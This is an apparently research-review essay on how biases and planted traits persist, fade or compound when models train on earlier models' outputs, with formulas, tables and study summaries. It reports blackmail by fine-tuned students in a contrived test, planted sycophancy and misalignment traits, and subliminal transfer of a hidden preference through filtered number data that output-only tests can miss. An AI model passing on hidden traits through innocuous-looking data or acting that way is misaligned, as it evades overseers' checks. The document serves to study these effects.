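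Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, gave an early and careful version of the argument. In their example, two-thirds of a set of photographs of female healthcare workers are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", but nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two. A classifier that maximises accuracy will label every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many photographs as the dataset already holds, the share labelled "nurse" in the combined set rises from 67% to 83%. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" is right 56% of the time instead of 67%, but it leaves the share unchanged.

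Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if a trait is about as common in the model's outputs as in its training data. The expected difference must be at most δ for any mix of labels in the data, because repeated training on model outputs can change that mix. A model meets this condition for any trait if it has learned the right probabilities to within δ and samples its answers from them, but it may not if it always gives its most probable answer.

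Their theorem covers a dataset that grows in every round by m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels. However many rounds follow, the bias in the model's outputs differs from the original by at most

(m + k)/m × δ.

If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ. The levelling-off rule gives the same final deviation when b is δ and λ is the human share of the new data. A small calibration error can therefore act as a recurrent bias. With no new human labels, m is zero and the theorem sets no limit, so only a model that copies perfectly is safe without them.

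The theorem also assumes that the model does not influence which photographs people take. The result does not carry over directly to a language model that writes whole documents, because such a model creates the context for each of its next words. For text, Riis proved the related result that a model that minimises the standard training loss on a large collection of texts learns the collection's next-word probabilities, provided it can represent them. Text sampled from those probabilities has the same statistics as the collection.

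The way training adjusts probabilities leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a model uses form A of a phrase 60% of the time and form B otherwise. Each example of A pushes the probability of A up in proportion to 0.4, and each example of B pushes it down in proportion to 0.6. If the examples are the model's own samples, the average push is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

Random drift is still possible, but it has no preferred direction. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) confirmed this in practice. When a model trained once on exact samples of its own answers, the spread of its probabilities stayed the same for five rounds. Models became overconfident under the self-training methods that the study replicated, mostly because they trained on each answer twice. The first pass changes the model, so on the second pass the answers are no longer fresh samples from it and their effects on it need not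 cancel out. The rest of the overconfidence came from a sampling rule that discards the least likely words.

*Break Step* (2026) traced a fast loss of variety in seven models to a similar detail. The sampler reused its random numbers in every generation, and the models kept their variety when it drew new ones. These findings show that recursive training need not add a bias. But repeated passes over the data and truncated sampling are common, so few pipelines probably have b exactly zero.

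### How closely real models copy

Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on three tasks. In the first, a classifier learned from 50,000 images, half of them dogs, and the dataset grew by 5,000 images in each of 90 rounds. Although the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. This classifier always gave its most probable label, but networks that fit their training data perfectly often reproduce the proportions of labels among images they cannot tell apart, so they can behave as if they were sampling labels.

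A model that labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking reproduced the proportions in the human labels much less faithfully. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model gave a female label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97%. For activities with mostly male labels, the shift was toward male. With an initial error of 20 points, the theorem's limit is far above 100%, so it could not rule out this growth.

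Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web, restarting from its original parameters in each of 13 rounds. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average number per completion rose much less with sampling, from 0.4 to 0.6, than with beam search, from 2.5 to 5.7.

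The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling, compared with 23% for the human text. GPT-2 therefore reproduced this trait poorly from the start, but its error did not build up. One reason may be that the growing dataset made later models more accurate.

How faithfully a single model copies its teachers also varies from trait to trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on other models' answers to 10,000 prompts. The resulting students were less likely than their teachers to doubt that the year was really 2026, but more likely to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The experiment covered one generation, so it does not show whether a second student would have moved further in either direction.

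### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues tested whether seven traits grow over many generations. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement), misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which included reckless financial advice. They introduced a trait by fine-tuning a model on a few examples of it, and this seed model generated the training data for the next cycle. They introduced the trait only once, so these runs tested an inherited deviation rather than a recurrent bias.

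The researchers used three training methods. In chat fine-tuning, each model learned from its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice. In document fine-tuning, used for three of the traits, each model learned from free-form documents. The third method, preference training, used pairs of answers. In the main chat and document runs, every cycle restarted from the initial model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly the answers to 12 test questions showed the trait. As before, a trait counted as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

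Only 12 of the 270 document runs met that definition. In the chat runs, results could depend on tiny changes in the data. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per cycle, the "lucky" trait grew in the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. More data made traits more stable but didn't make them grow. In one set of runs, "bliss" lasted for 20 cycles at roughly its original strength.

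Roe and colleagues then repeated chat runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds. In half of the repeats they kept the original seed model, and in the other half they trained a new one. The table shows how many repeats met the definition of amplification again.

| Trait | Same seed model | New seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
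| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

For most traits, the growth looks like random drift, which is strong when a generation passes on only 30 or 40 examples. Hopelessness is different, because it grew again in most repeats that used the same seed model. The column for new seed models is less informative than it looks. Going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the hopelessness score from about 5 to about 40, so a newly trained seed model often failed to acquire the trait, which then had little chance to be amplified.

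When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually got worse. The "lucky" model produced strings of emojis, and a hopeless one repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural defence, since nobody would want to use such a model. Their sycophancy runs weaken that argument, because those models became repetitive in their praise but still seemed fluent while endorsing plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

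The 15-point threshold detects large changes better than small ones. A trait that gained two points per cycle would need eight cycles to reach it, and a seed model that already scored above 85 could never gain 15 points. The 20-cycle runs are better evidence against slow growth, but they cover only one trait. The planted traits were also extreme. Roe and colleagues write in their summary that they chose such traits because they had seen no amplification in more realistic set-ups. This makes the lack of growth more reassuring, but a model that restarts from ordinary behaviour may lose an extreme trait more easily than a mild one.

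### Training that prefers the latest model

The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always took the preferred answer from the latest model and the rejected answer from the initial model, which did not have the planted trait. They then continued training from the latest model. This imitates a developer who keeps updating a model for users who consistently prefer its newest version.

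Under these conditions, "lucky" and "bliss" grew strongly in Qwen3-4B across a wide range of settings, sometimes until the score was close to its maximum. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. The sentences in the answers became much shorter, but GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the answers as coherent. A developer could therefore miss this kind of growth more easily than a collapse into emojis.

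The trait grows because of the difference between the two answers in each pair. The latest model writes the preferred answer, and the initial model writes the rejected one. If the latest model is a little more optimistic than the initial model, training on the pairs makes the next model more optimistic still, and that model then writes the next preferred answers. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy target answers, whereas training on these pairs moves it in the direction in which the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, so the comparison need not be with the initial model.

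When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth almost disappeared. The pairs still favoured the trait, but each model had to acquire it again, so the changes could not add up across cycles. The main exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

Continuing from the latest model is not enough to produce reliable growth. Training Qwen3-4B continuously on its own documents, without preference pairs, produced no amplification. A similar test with chat answers also failed to reproduce the DPO result, though hopelessness grew in some continuing chat runs. Growth was reliable when continuous training was combined with a repeated preference. The preference is a form of selection, so this exception does not contradict the argument about faithful copying.

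### An owl preference passed on through numbers

In most of these experiments, a reader could see the trait in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the numbers alone. Afterwards, the student often named that animal as its favourite.

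The strength of the effect varied greatly. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and preferences passed on less well through chess moves than through numbers. One of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that a student named the teacher's favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters, but 87% of the time when training could change only a very small add-on, known as a low-rank adapter.

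Researchers still dispute the mechanism. Feng and colleagues describe one proposal, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated words or numbers, which then appear more often in the teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss used to train the teacher.

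In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended the experiment from one generation to ten. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls, then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining answers and used it to produce the numbers for the next generation.

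The researchers gave each model 20 prompts asking it to choose an animal and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The teacher mentioned them every time. Averaged over three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Part of the initial drop may come from the change from training on text about owls to training on numbers.

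Learning to prefer owls shifts a model's internal activity in a certain direction. Vo and colleagues also measured each later model's shift in that direction as a fraction of the teacher's shift. To keep the measure independent, they derived the direction from the teachers of the other two chains. The fraction was about 0.75 in the first generation and still 0.575 in the tenth.

The two measures could even give different results on whether the trait was present. When the researchers removed the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question), the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Their internal shift was smaller than with the system prompt but still positive on every prompt. The researchers then added a tenth-generation model's shift to the activity of the untrained base model, again without the system prompt. Across the three chains,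 the base model mentioned owls in up to 19% of its answers. A developer who tested only the models' answers could conclude that the preference had gone when it was only inactive.

These figures come from favourable chains, since the researchers chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their answers passed the filter. That share determined how much data the first student received, and it ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few answers passed the filter and the trait died out. The study also covers only one trait in one model and uses low-rank adapters, which are known to strengthen the effect.

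In the three chains where the trait survived, it faded more slowly over time. The owl rate fell by about 14% of its current value per generation up to the fifth generation, and by about 7% after that. The decline in the internal measure slowed from 4.5% per generation to 1.5%. A constant restoring rate λ would remove the same percentage each generation, so the simple decay rule does not fit.

The internal measure fits a power law well, falling by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. At that rate, 0.45 of the teacher's shift would remain at generation 100. The trait would eventually fade to nothing on this curve, but Vo and colleagues note that ten generations are too few to distinguish such a slow decline from one that stops at a floor above zero. If there is a floor, a preference introduced once could last indefinitely, even though every model starts from a base without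 it. The researchers suggest continuing a chain past the point where its models stop mentioning owls, to find out whether a model that never expresses the preference can still pass it on.

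## Whether the bias enters once or in every generation, and in what form

Vo and colleagues introduced a bias once, by giving one model a preference for owls that later models could acquire only from the numbers their predecessors generated. In the chains that Griffiths and Kalish analysed, the bias acts in every generation, because every learner applies the same prior to its predecessor's data. Much of the disagreement between the views comes from treating these two situations as the same.

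### How one rule covers both cases

As before, each generation removes a share λ of the existing deviation d(t) and adds a push b:

d(t+1) = (1 − λ) × d(t) + b.

A push added in one generation shrinks to (1 − λ)b in the next and (1 − λ)²b in the one after. After t generations, the deviation is what remains of the starting deviation plus what remains of every push since:

d(t) = (1 − λ)^t × d(0) + b × [1 + (1 − λ) + … + (1 − λ)^(t−1)].

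An inherited deviation appears only in the first term, and a recurrent bias appears only in the second. With a pull, the first term shrinks toward zero and the bracket approaches 1/λ, so the deviation approaches b/λ regardless of its starting value.

A small push can build up a long way if the pull is weak. A push of 1 point per generation levels off at 10 points if λ is 10%, but at 100 points if λ is 1%. Reaching half of that level takes about 7 generations in the first case and 69 in the second.

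An experimenter can see either decay or growth, depending on the starting point. With a push of 1 point and a pull of 10%, a trait planted at 80 points falls to 34 after ten generations and 19 after twenty. In the same pipeline with nothing planted, the score rises from 0 to 6.5 and then 8.8 over the same periods. Both chains are approaching 10. Planting a strong trait therefore works well for measuring λ but poorly for detecting b.

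When every generation restarts from the same base model, the base model usually supplies both the pull and the push. If its deviation is B, each generation moves a share λ of the way towards B, so the push is λ × B and the chain settles at B. Vo and colleagues' base model never mentioned owls, so B was zero by that measure, and the preference could only persist or fade. A slightly sycophantic base model would make an extremely sycophantic chain less sycophantic and a neutral chain more sycophantic.

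The same kind of pull can arise when people are in the loop. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers and a language model that influence each other's writing. In its equations, the largest gap between the current state and the final one shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. That factor sets a minimum restoring rate, but the final state need not match how people wrote before they had the language model.

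### What the distinction settles

The table sorts the main studies by what entered the chain and how often.

| Study | Source of the deviation | When it acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, chat and document training | A planted trait | Once | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Vo and colleagues | A planted preference | Once | Faded slowly |
| Roe and colleagues, continuing preference training | A planted trait, plus a preference for the latest model's answers | Trait once, preference every round | Grew |
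| Griffiths and Kalish | A shared prior | Every generation | Settled at the prior |
| Ren and colleagues | A shared prior, with the likeliest hypothesis adopted | Every generation | Moved to a peak of the prior |
| Wang and colleagues | Always writing the likeliest word | Every generation | Rose, then levelled off |
| Liu and Han | Penalties on repeated words | Every generation | Levelled off |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Not isolated | Probably every generation | Rose on some measures |

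Roe and colleagues present their results as evidence against the worry that a bias "snowballs" once it enters the loop. Their evidence supports this view for a trait introduced only once. It does not contradict Ren and colleagues' theorem, which is about a preference that every learner applies again. The exception Roe and colleagues report fits this distinction, because the trait grew reliably when each round of continued training added a new preference for it.

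The distinction does not determine how large b and λ are in the pipelines developers use, nor does it explain the gender results. Proskurina and colleagues' SoFA score doubled over five rounds when training continued from the latest model. When training restarted each round, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.66 in the first round, then moved between 0.57 and 0.76, and ended at 0.66. A stronger pull under restarts would explain the difference, but the push could come from the model's original stereotypes, the sampling settings or something else.

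Some results don't fit the rule. Guo and colleagues measured compositionality, the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar grammatical structure. In their unfiltered loop, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificial, perfectly regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains ended close together, as expected if both were pulled towards the same fixed level. But with a constant b and a λ between 0 and 1, a deviation moves towards its final level without changing direction, so at least two processes must have been involved.

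### Conversion, reweighting and sharpening

The rule treats the push as a fixed amount, but its size can depend on how common a form already is. Suppose writers choose between two forms, A and B. A pipeline can favour A in at least three ways.

In **conversion**, the model turns a fixed share of one form into the other, as mutation does. If it replaces 1% of the Bs with As and 0.5% of the As with Bs each generation, A's share settles at two-thirds. Unlike the other two kinds of bias, conversion can also introduce a form missing from the training text.

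In **reweighting**, the pipeline multiplies the odds of A (the number of As for each B) by the same factor every generation, as selection does in a population. If A and B are equally common, a filter that keeps 105 texts with A for every 100 with B has a factor of 1.05. Over 20 generations, this factor multiplies the odds by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65.

In **sharpening**, the model exaggerates whichever form is already more common. The usual cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature T of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned. At 0.9, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the next model learns the sharpened proportions exactly, odds of 1.1 become

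1.1^(1/0.9¹⁰) = 1.3 after 10 generations and 1.1^(1/0.9³⁰) = 9.5 after 30.

The next table gives A's share when the starting odds are 1.1. The figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that learning is exact and nothing else shifts the share.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion (1% one way, 0.5% back) | 52.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 56.1% | 57.6% | 63.5% |
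| Reweighting (factor 1.05) | 52.4% | 53.6% | 64.2% | 74.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| Sharpening (temperature 0.9) | 52.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 68.7% | 90.5% | almost 100% |

After one generation, conversion and sharpening look the same. After 30, conversion has added about 5 points and sharpening 38.

Only reweighting and sharpening compound. The effect of reweighting is easiest to see when a form is rare. At a factor of 1.05, a phrase that starts at 10 uses per million words gains half a use per million in the first generation. By the hundredth, it has reached about 1,300 per million and is gaining more than 60 per generation. Sharpening instead compounds the logarithm of the odds, multiplying it in each generation. In both cases, A's share must eventually level off near 100%.

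Sharpening favors whichever form is already more common rather than a particular form, so A loses if it starts at 48%. If one rare form competes with one common form, sampling at temperature 0.9 would cut the rare one from 10 per million to about 2.8 per million in a single generation. Phrases are more complicated because a language model samples one word at a time. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" is rare overall, but once a sentence has begun "It's not just", the second half may be the most likely continuation. Low-temperature sampling could then make the full construction more common.

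The closest biological counterpart to sharpening is positive frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant gains an advantage by being common. Mutation bias is therefore a good comparison for conversion but a poor one for the compounding forms.

### Which forms the studies contain

Temperatures below 1 are common in these experiments. Guo and colleagues generated text at 0.8. Proskurina and colleagues compared four temperatures and chose 0.9 because it gave the best balance between resemblance to human biographies and variety of vocabulary. This may mean that the model's learned probabilities were too spread out, in which case the lower temperature partly corrected an error. The choice of 0.9 also shows why exact learning is a strong assumption. A developer can't work out the net effect from the temperature alone.

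The simulation in which Wang and colleagues weighted training data by the previous model's probabilities also sharpened the distribution, with the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Their GPT-2 experiment sharpened it further by always choosing the most likely word, which is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

Liu and Han's penalties resemble reweighting, because they lower the odds of words that a passage has already used. Yet the rate of function words levelled off. The penalties don't affect the first use of a word, and the models restarted from their base versions each time. So a form of bias that can compound may not do so in a given pipeline. For example, the effect of sharpening at a temperature of 0.9 stops growing if a pull then removes more than 10% of the log-odds in each generation.

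The preference training by Roe and colleagues probably comes closest to real compounding. Each round pushes the model further in the direction in which it already differs from the initial model. If each round adds half of the existing difference and training continues from the latest model, a difference of 10 points grows to 15 and then 22.5. If training restarts from the initial model each round, the model acquires only the added half, so 10 points shrink to 5 and then 2.5. This simple calculation reproduces both of their main results, and Roe and colleagues describe the continuing case as a compounding pressure. But they scored the traits on a scale that ends at 100, which makes it hard to tell a compounding rise from a steady one.

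They also measured how widely the models spread probability over possible continuations. This spread increased at first as the trait grew, whereas low-temperature sharpening would have reduced it. The growth therefore came from a push towards the trait, not from a general narrowing of the outputs.

### When a small bias outruns chance

A recurrent bias can be real and still be invisible, because each generation is a finite sample. Riis gives the variance that one complete rewriting adds to a form's share p as p(1 − p)/M. Here M is the number of independent places where the model chooses between the forms, which can be far smaller than the number of words in the corpus. After t generations, chance has typically moved the share by √(t × p(1 − p)/M). A constant bias has moved it by t × b. The two are equal when

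t = p(1 − p)/(M × b²).

With M = 10,000 samples per generation, a share of p = 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 percentage points per generation (b = 0.001), the accumulated bias equals the typical shift from random sampling after 25 generations. Each is then 2.5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that p stays roughly constant and that nothing pulls the share back.

Because b is squared, a bias one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many generations to exceed chance. That number falls in proportion to the number of choices per generation, so with a million choices the bias in this example would exceed chance in the first generation. Averaging 25 independent chains would also show the bias after one generation about as clearly as a single chain shows it after 25.

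In the smallest chat runs by Roe and colleagues, each generation passed 30 examples to the next. If each example either shows a trait or does not, and half of them do, a bias of 1 percentage point per generation would take 83 generations to shift the trait's frequency as much as random sampling typically would in that time. With 1,000 examples, the size of their largest sets, it would take 2.5 generations. The small runs could therefore reveal explosive growth in a trait, but they had almost no power to detect a slow build-up.

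Rewriting only part of the corpus makes a bias harder to see. If the model rewrites a random quarter of a fixed-size corpus each generation, Riis's variance formula gives 7/16 of the variance of a complete rewriting. If the bias affects only the rewritten quarter, its effect per generation falls further, to a quarter of its former size, so the crossing point in the main example moves from 25 generations to 175.

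Chance also limits how long a bias can act, because a form that reaches 0% may never return. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated this limit for a model that copies frequencies without bias. The probability that two randomly chosen words in the same context differ falls by a fraction 1/M in each generation, where M is the number of choices per generation. If two forms start out equally common, one takes over after at least M generations on average, which is at least 10,000 generations when M is 10,000. A bias larger than about 0.005 percentage points per generation could match the effect of chance within that time. Similarly, in population genetics, selection becomes ineffective when its strength falls below roughly one divided by the population size.

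Random losses can themselves act like a bias towards generic wording in longer phrases, even though the expected change for single words is zero. In Riis's experiment with texts by Doyle, Austen and Darwin, only 17% to 21% of the original three-word sequences survived 12 complete rewritings, roughly half the survival rate of single words. When the model had lost every sequence that began with a given pair of words, it fell back on a shorter context, where common continuations are more likely. Riis concludes that common forms gain a compounding advantage over rare ones.

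### Why more data cannot cure a fixed bias

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng treat recursive training as a random walk. Each generation estimates a parameter from data the previous generation produced, and the change from the old estimate to the new one is a step of the walk. If the estimates are unbiased, the steps don't tend in any particular direction, but the expected error still grows. If the estimates are biased, every step tends in the same direction.

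Their simplest example is estimating the average of a bell curve. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous curve and uses the mean of those numbers as the centre of the next. With constant n, the variance of the estimate after T generations is T/n, so it grows without limit. If the number of draws doubles each generation, the variance never exceeds 2/n, because each generation adds half as much variance as the one before.

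Xu, He and Cheng then worked out how fast the samples must grow to keep the estimate close to the truth. How fast depends on how the bias shrinks with sample size:

| Bias in one generation | Growth in sample size that is enough |
|---|---|
| None, or shrinking like 1/n | Slightly faster than the generation number t |
| Shrinking like 1/√n | Faster than t² |
| Fixed, whatever the sample size | No rate is enough |

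Many ordinary statistical biases belong in the first row, as does the pull of a Bayesian prior. In the earlier example, the prior favours a 90% rate and human writers use form A 60% of the time. With n examples per generation, the push in the first generation is 3/(n + 10). If n stays at 1,000, the chain eventually moves 30 percentage points. If n instead grows from 1,000 in the first generation to 4,000 in the second, 9,000 in the third and so on, the pushes add up to only about half a point.

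A temperature of 0.9 and a filter that favours one form by 5% both belong in the last row. Both change the proportions by the same factor whether the model writes a thousand words or a trillion. The theorem assumes that each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, so it does not rule out other remedies, such as adding fresh human text.

A simulation in the paper shows that error in one generation can be a poor guide to error after many. Each generation drew 200 numbers. One method averaged only 100 of them, which discarded half the data but introduced no bias. The other averaged all 200 and then added about 0.07. Both had the same average squared error in one generation, so a one-step test would not distinguish their accuracy. Over 100 generations, the random errors of the first method add up to a typical distance of 1 unit in each dimension, while the constant shift in the second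 adds up to about 7. In the simulations, the biased method's estimates moved away from the true value much faster.

### An experiment that would tell the forms apart

No study described so far has identified the form of a recurrent bias in a full training loop. An experimenter could do so with a choice that barely affects meaning, such as between "toward" and "towards". The experimenter would make several copies of a human corpus that differ only in the share of "toward" among the two spellings, train a model on each copy, and count both spellings in the text each model generates. With the same settings as in the earlier calculations, the share of "toward" would change in one generation by the following number of percentage points.

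| Starting share | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversion | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Reweighting | 0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Sharpening | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 0 |

Identifying the form of the bias requires comparing the effects across the row, because a single starting share is not enough. At 90%, for instance, reweighting and sharpening both raise the share. With a million choices between the spellings, chance would move a 50% share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so even the smallest effects in the table would be measurable.

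Kovač and colleagues used a similar design, with five political mixtures of tweets. The extreme mixtures became more moderate, which resembles conversion and is the opposite of sharpening. But the researchers kept earlier data and added new human tweets in each generation, and either could have caused the moderation.

A full version would also need a chain that starts from unedited human text, since any steady movement there must come from a recurrent bias. Vo and colleagues ran a control of this kind, with no planted preference, for two generations. Repeating every chain at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the change comes from the sampler. Running the chains for 30 generations would test whether the pattern measured in the first generation predicts the later ones. If it does not, the models' biases are changing as training proceeds, and no calculation based on a single generation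 can predict where the chain will end.

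## How far fresh human data and restarting from the base model hold the bias back

A developer can limit a recurrent bias without knowing its cause by adding human text to the training data, keeping old data or restarting from the base model. Researchers disagree about how well these measures work, partly because most proofs concern random error, which behaves differently from a bias.

### Three ways to build the training set

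Suppose every model reproduces the average of its training text and then adds a bias of b. The first model trains only on human text, so its outputs differ from the human average by b.

Under full replacement, each later model trains only on its predecessor's outputs. Every generation adds another b, so the deviation after t generations is b × t.

If a fixed share of each training set is human text and the newest model writes the rest, that share is the restoring rate λ. The deviation levels off at b/λ, which is 10b with 10% human text and 2b with 50%.

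The third option is to keep the original human text and every later batch, all of equal size. Model t then trains on one human batch and t − 1 batches from earlier models. If the average deviation of this pool is m(t), the model's outputs deviate by m(t) + b. These outputs join the pool, and its new average is

m(t+1) = [t × m(t) + m(t) + b] / (t + 1) = m(t) + b/(t + 1).

The pool starts at zero, so the outputs of model t deviate by

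d(t) = b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t).

This sum has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. The table gives the deviation as a multiple of b.

| Training set | Generation 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model's text only | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 10% human, 90% newest model | 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% human, 50% newest model | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
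| All past data, no new human text | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
| All past data, each new batch 10% human | 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 10 |

When the training pool keeps all earlier text, the deviation has no limit but grows slowly. It would take more than 12,000 generations to pass 10b, a level that a chain with 10% human text approaches within a few dozen generations. Growth is slow because the pool still contains the human text and the text from early models, which had deviated very little.

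This result depends on equal batches. Each generation raises the pool's average by b times the newest batch's share of the pool. If each batch doubles the pool, that share is always one half, and the deviation grows by b/2 per generation without slowing. Real training sets have not grown in equal steps. Meta trained its first three Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024).

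Human text and old data also restrain a bias that would otherwise compound. If a form starts at 50% and the filter from the previous section multiplies its odds by 1.05 in each generation, full replacement would bring it to 99% after 100 generations. With 10% human text it would level off at about 62%, and with all past data kept it would reach only 56% by generation 100.

### Why keeping old data controls chance better than bias

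Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied accumulation in linear regression, where each new model fits a line to data that earlier models generated with added noise. They proved that the noise from round i reaches the final model divided by i. If the noise is independent from round to round and averages zero, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error is proportional to

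1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under full replacement, the squared error is proportional to t.

A bias pushes in the same direction every generation, so its contributions don't cancel, and under accumulation they shrink only as 1/t. Suppose a single generation typically errs by 1 point through chance and has a bias of 1 point. After 100 generations of accumulation, the typical chance error is 1.3 points and the accumulated bias is 5.2 points. Under full replacement, the chance error is 10 points and the bias is 100 points.

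Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because they assume that the noise averages to zero. But their formula for how each round's noise enters the final model is plain algebra, so it holds for noise with any average. If the average is a constant b, the formula gives the sum derived above. They also list the amplification of artefacts (flaws that models introduce) separately from the growing test error they studied.

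Later proofs also rely on errors that average zero or nearly zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses independent errors with zero mean and extends the regression result from the average over many chains to almost every individual chain. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) cover a much wider range of models trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under smoothness conditions, these models stay close to the truth even as the human share of the pool approaches zero. The number of samples needed in each generation grows only slightly with the planned number of generations.

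Their proof splits the error into two parts. The main part averages to zero and produces the 1/t² terms. The other part may not average to zero, and their bound on it contains the logarithm of the number of generations, much like the sum for a constant bias. This second part does no harm because it shrinks quickly as the sample size grows. The bias from a low sampling temperature would not shrink this way.

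The smoothness conditions also matter. Barzilai and Shamir constructed artificial cases in which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed probability of being badly wrong, even though the training set still contains all the human data.

The closest proof for a biased chain is in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026). In their model, a filter keeps only the outputs closest to some target and adds them to a pool that still holds all earlier data. Keeping the original data does not stop the pool's average from moving all the way to the target, and the pool's variance falls towards zero as a power of the generation number. The filter's push on the average disappears at the target, so the deviation has a limit, unlike one caused by a constant b.

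The language-model experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues look more reassuring. The researchers trained small models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. When they replaced the data each round, the models became worse at predicting the original stories. When they kept all the data, the models did equally well or better, even at a sampling temperature of 0.3, which strongly favors the likeliest words. However, test loss, the measure used here, reflects prediction as a whole and can hide a change in one trait. The models that kept all the data also trained on more text each round. The stories used as real data were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

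Accumulation worked less well for their image models. The test error of a model that generated celebrity faces still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces seemed to lose details such as glasses. A recurrent bias could cause this, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

### Whether the human data must be fresh

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, had already reported that old data were not enough to hold the bias back. They trained image generators from scratch in every generation. When a face generator learned only from its predecessor's pictures, a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger each time. They suggest that the pattern may come from the network's architecture, which would make it a recurrent bias. They then kept all 70,000 real photographs in the training data and added a growing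 pool of generated ones. The pattern still appeared, but less prominently, and the pictures moved away from the real ones more slowly, as they should when a recurrent bias acts on accumulating data.

In another design, every generation received new real data. The chain's distance from the real data settled at a value that did not depend on how good the first model was, as the levelling-off rule predicts.

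Alemohammad and colleagues also tested biased sampling, which makes a model generate more typical examples and fewer unusual ones. In one simulation with a bell curve, each generation trained on 100 real and 900 generated points, and the generated points had only 80% of the model's variance. If sampling error is ignored, the variance v settles where

v = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v,

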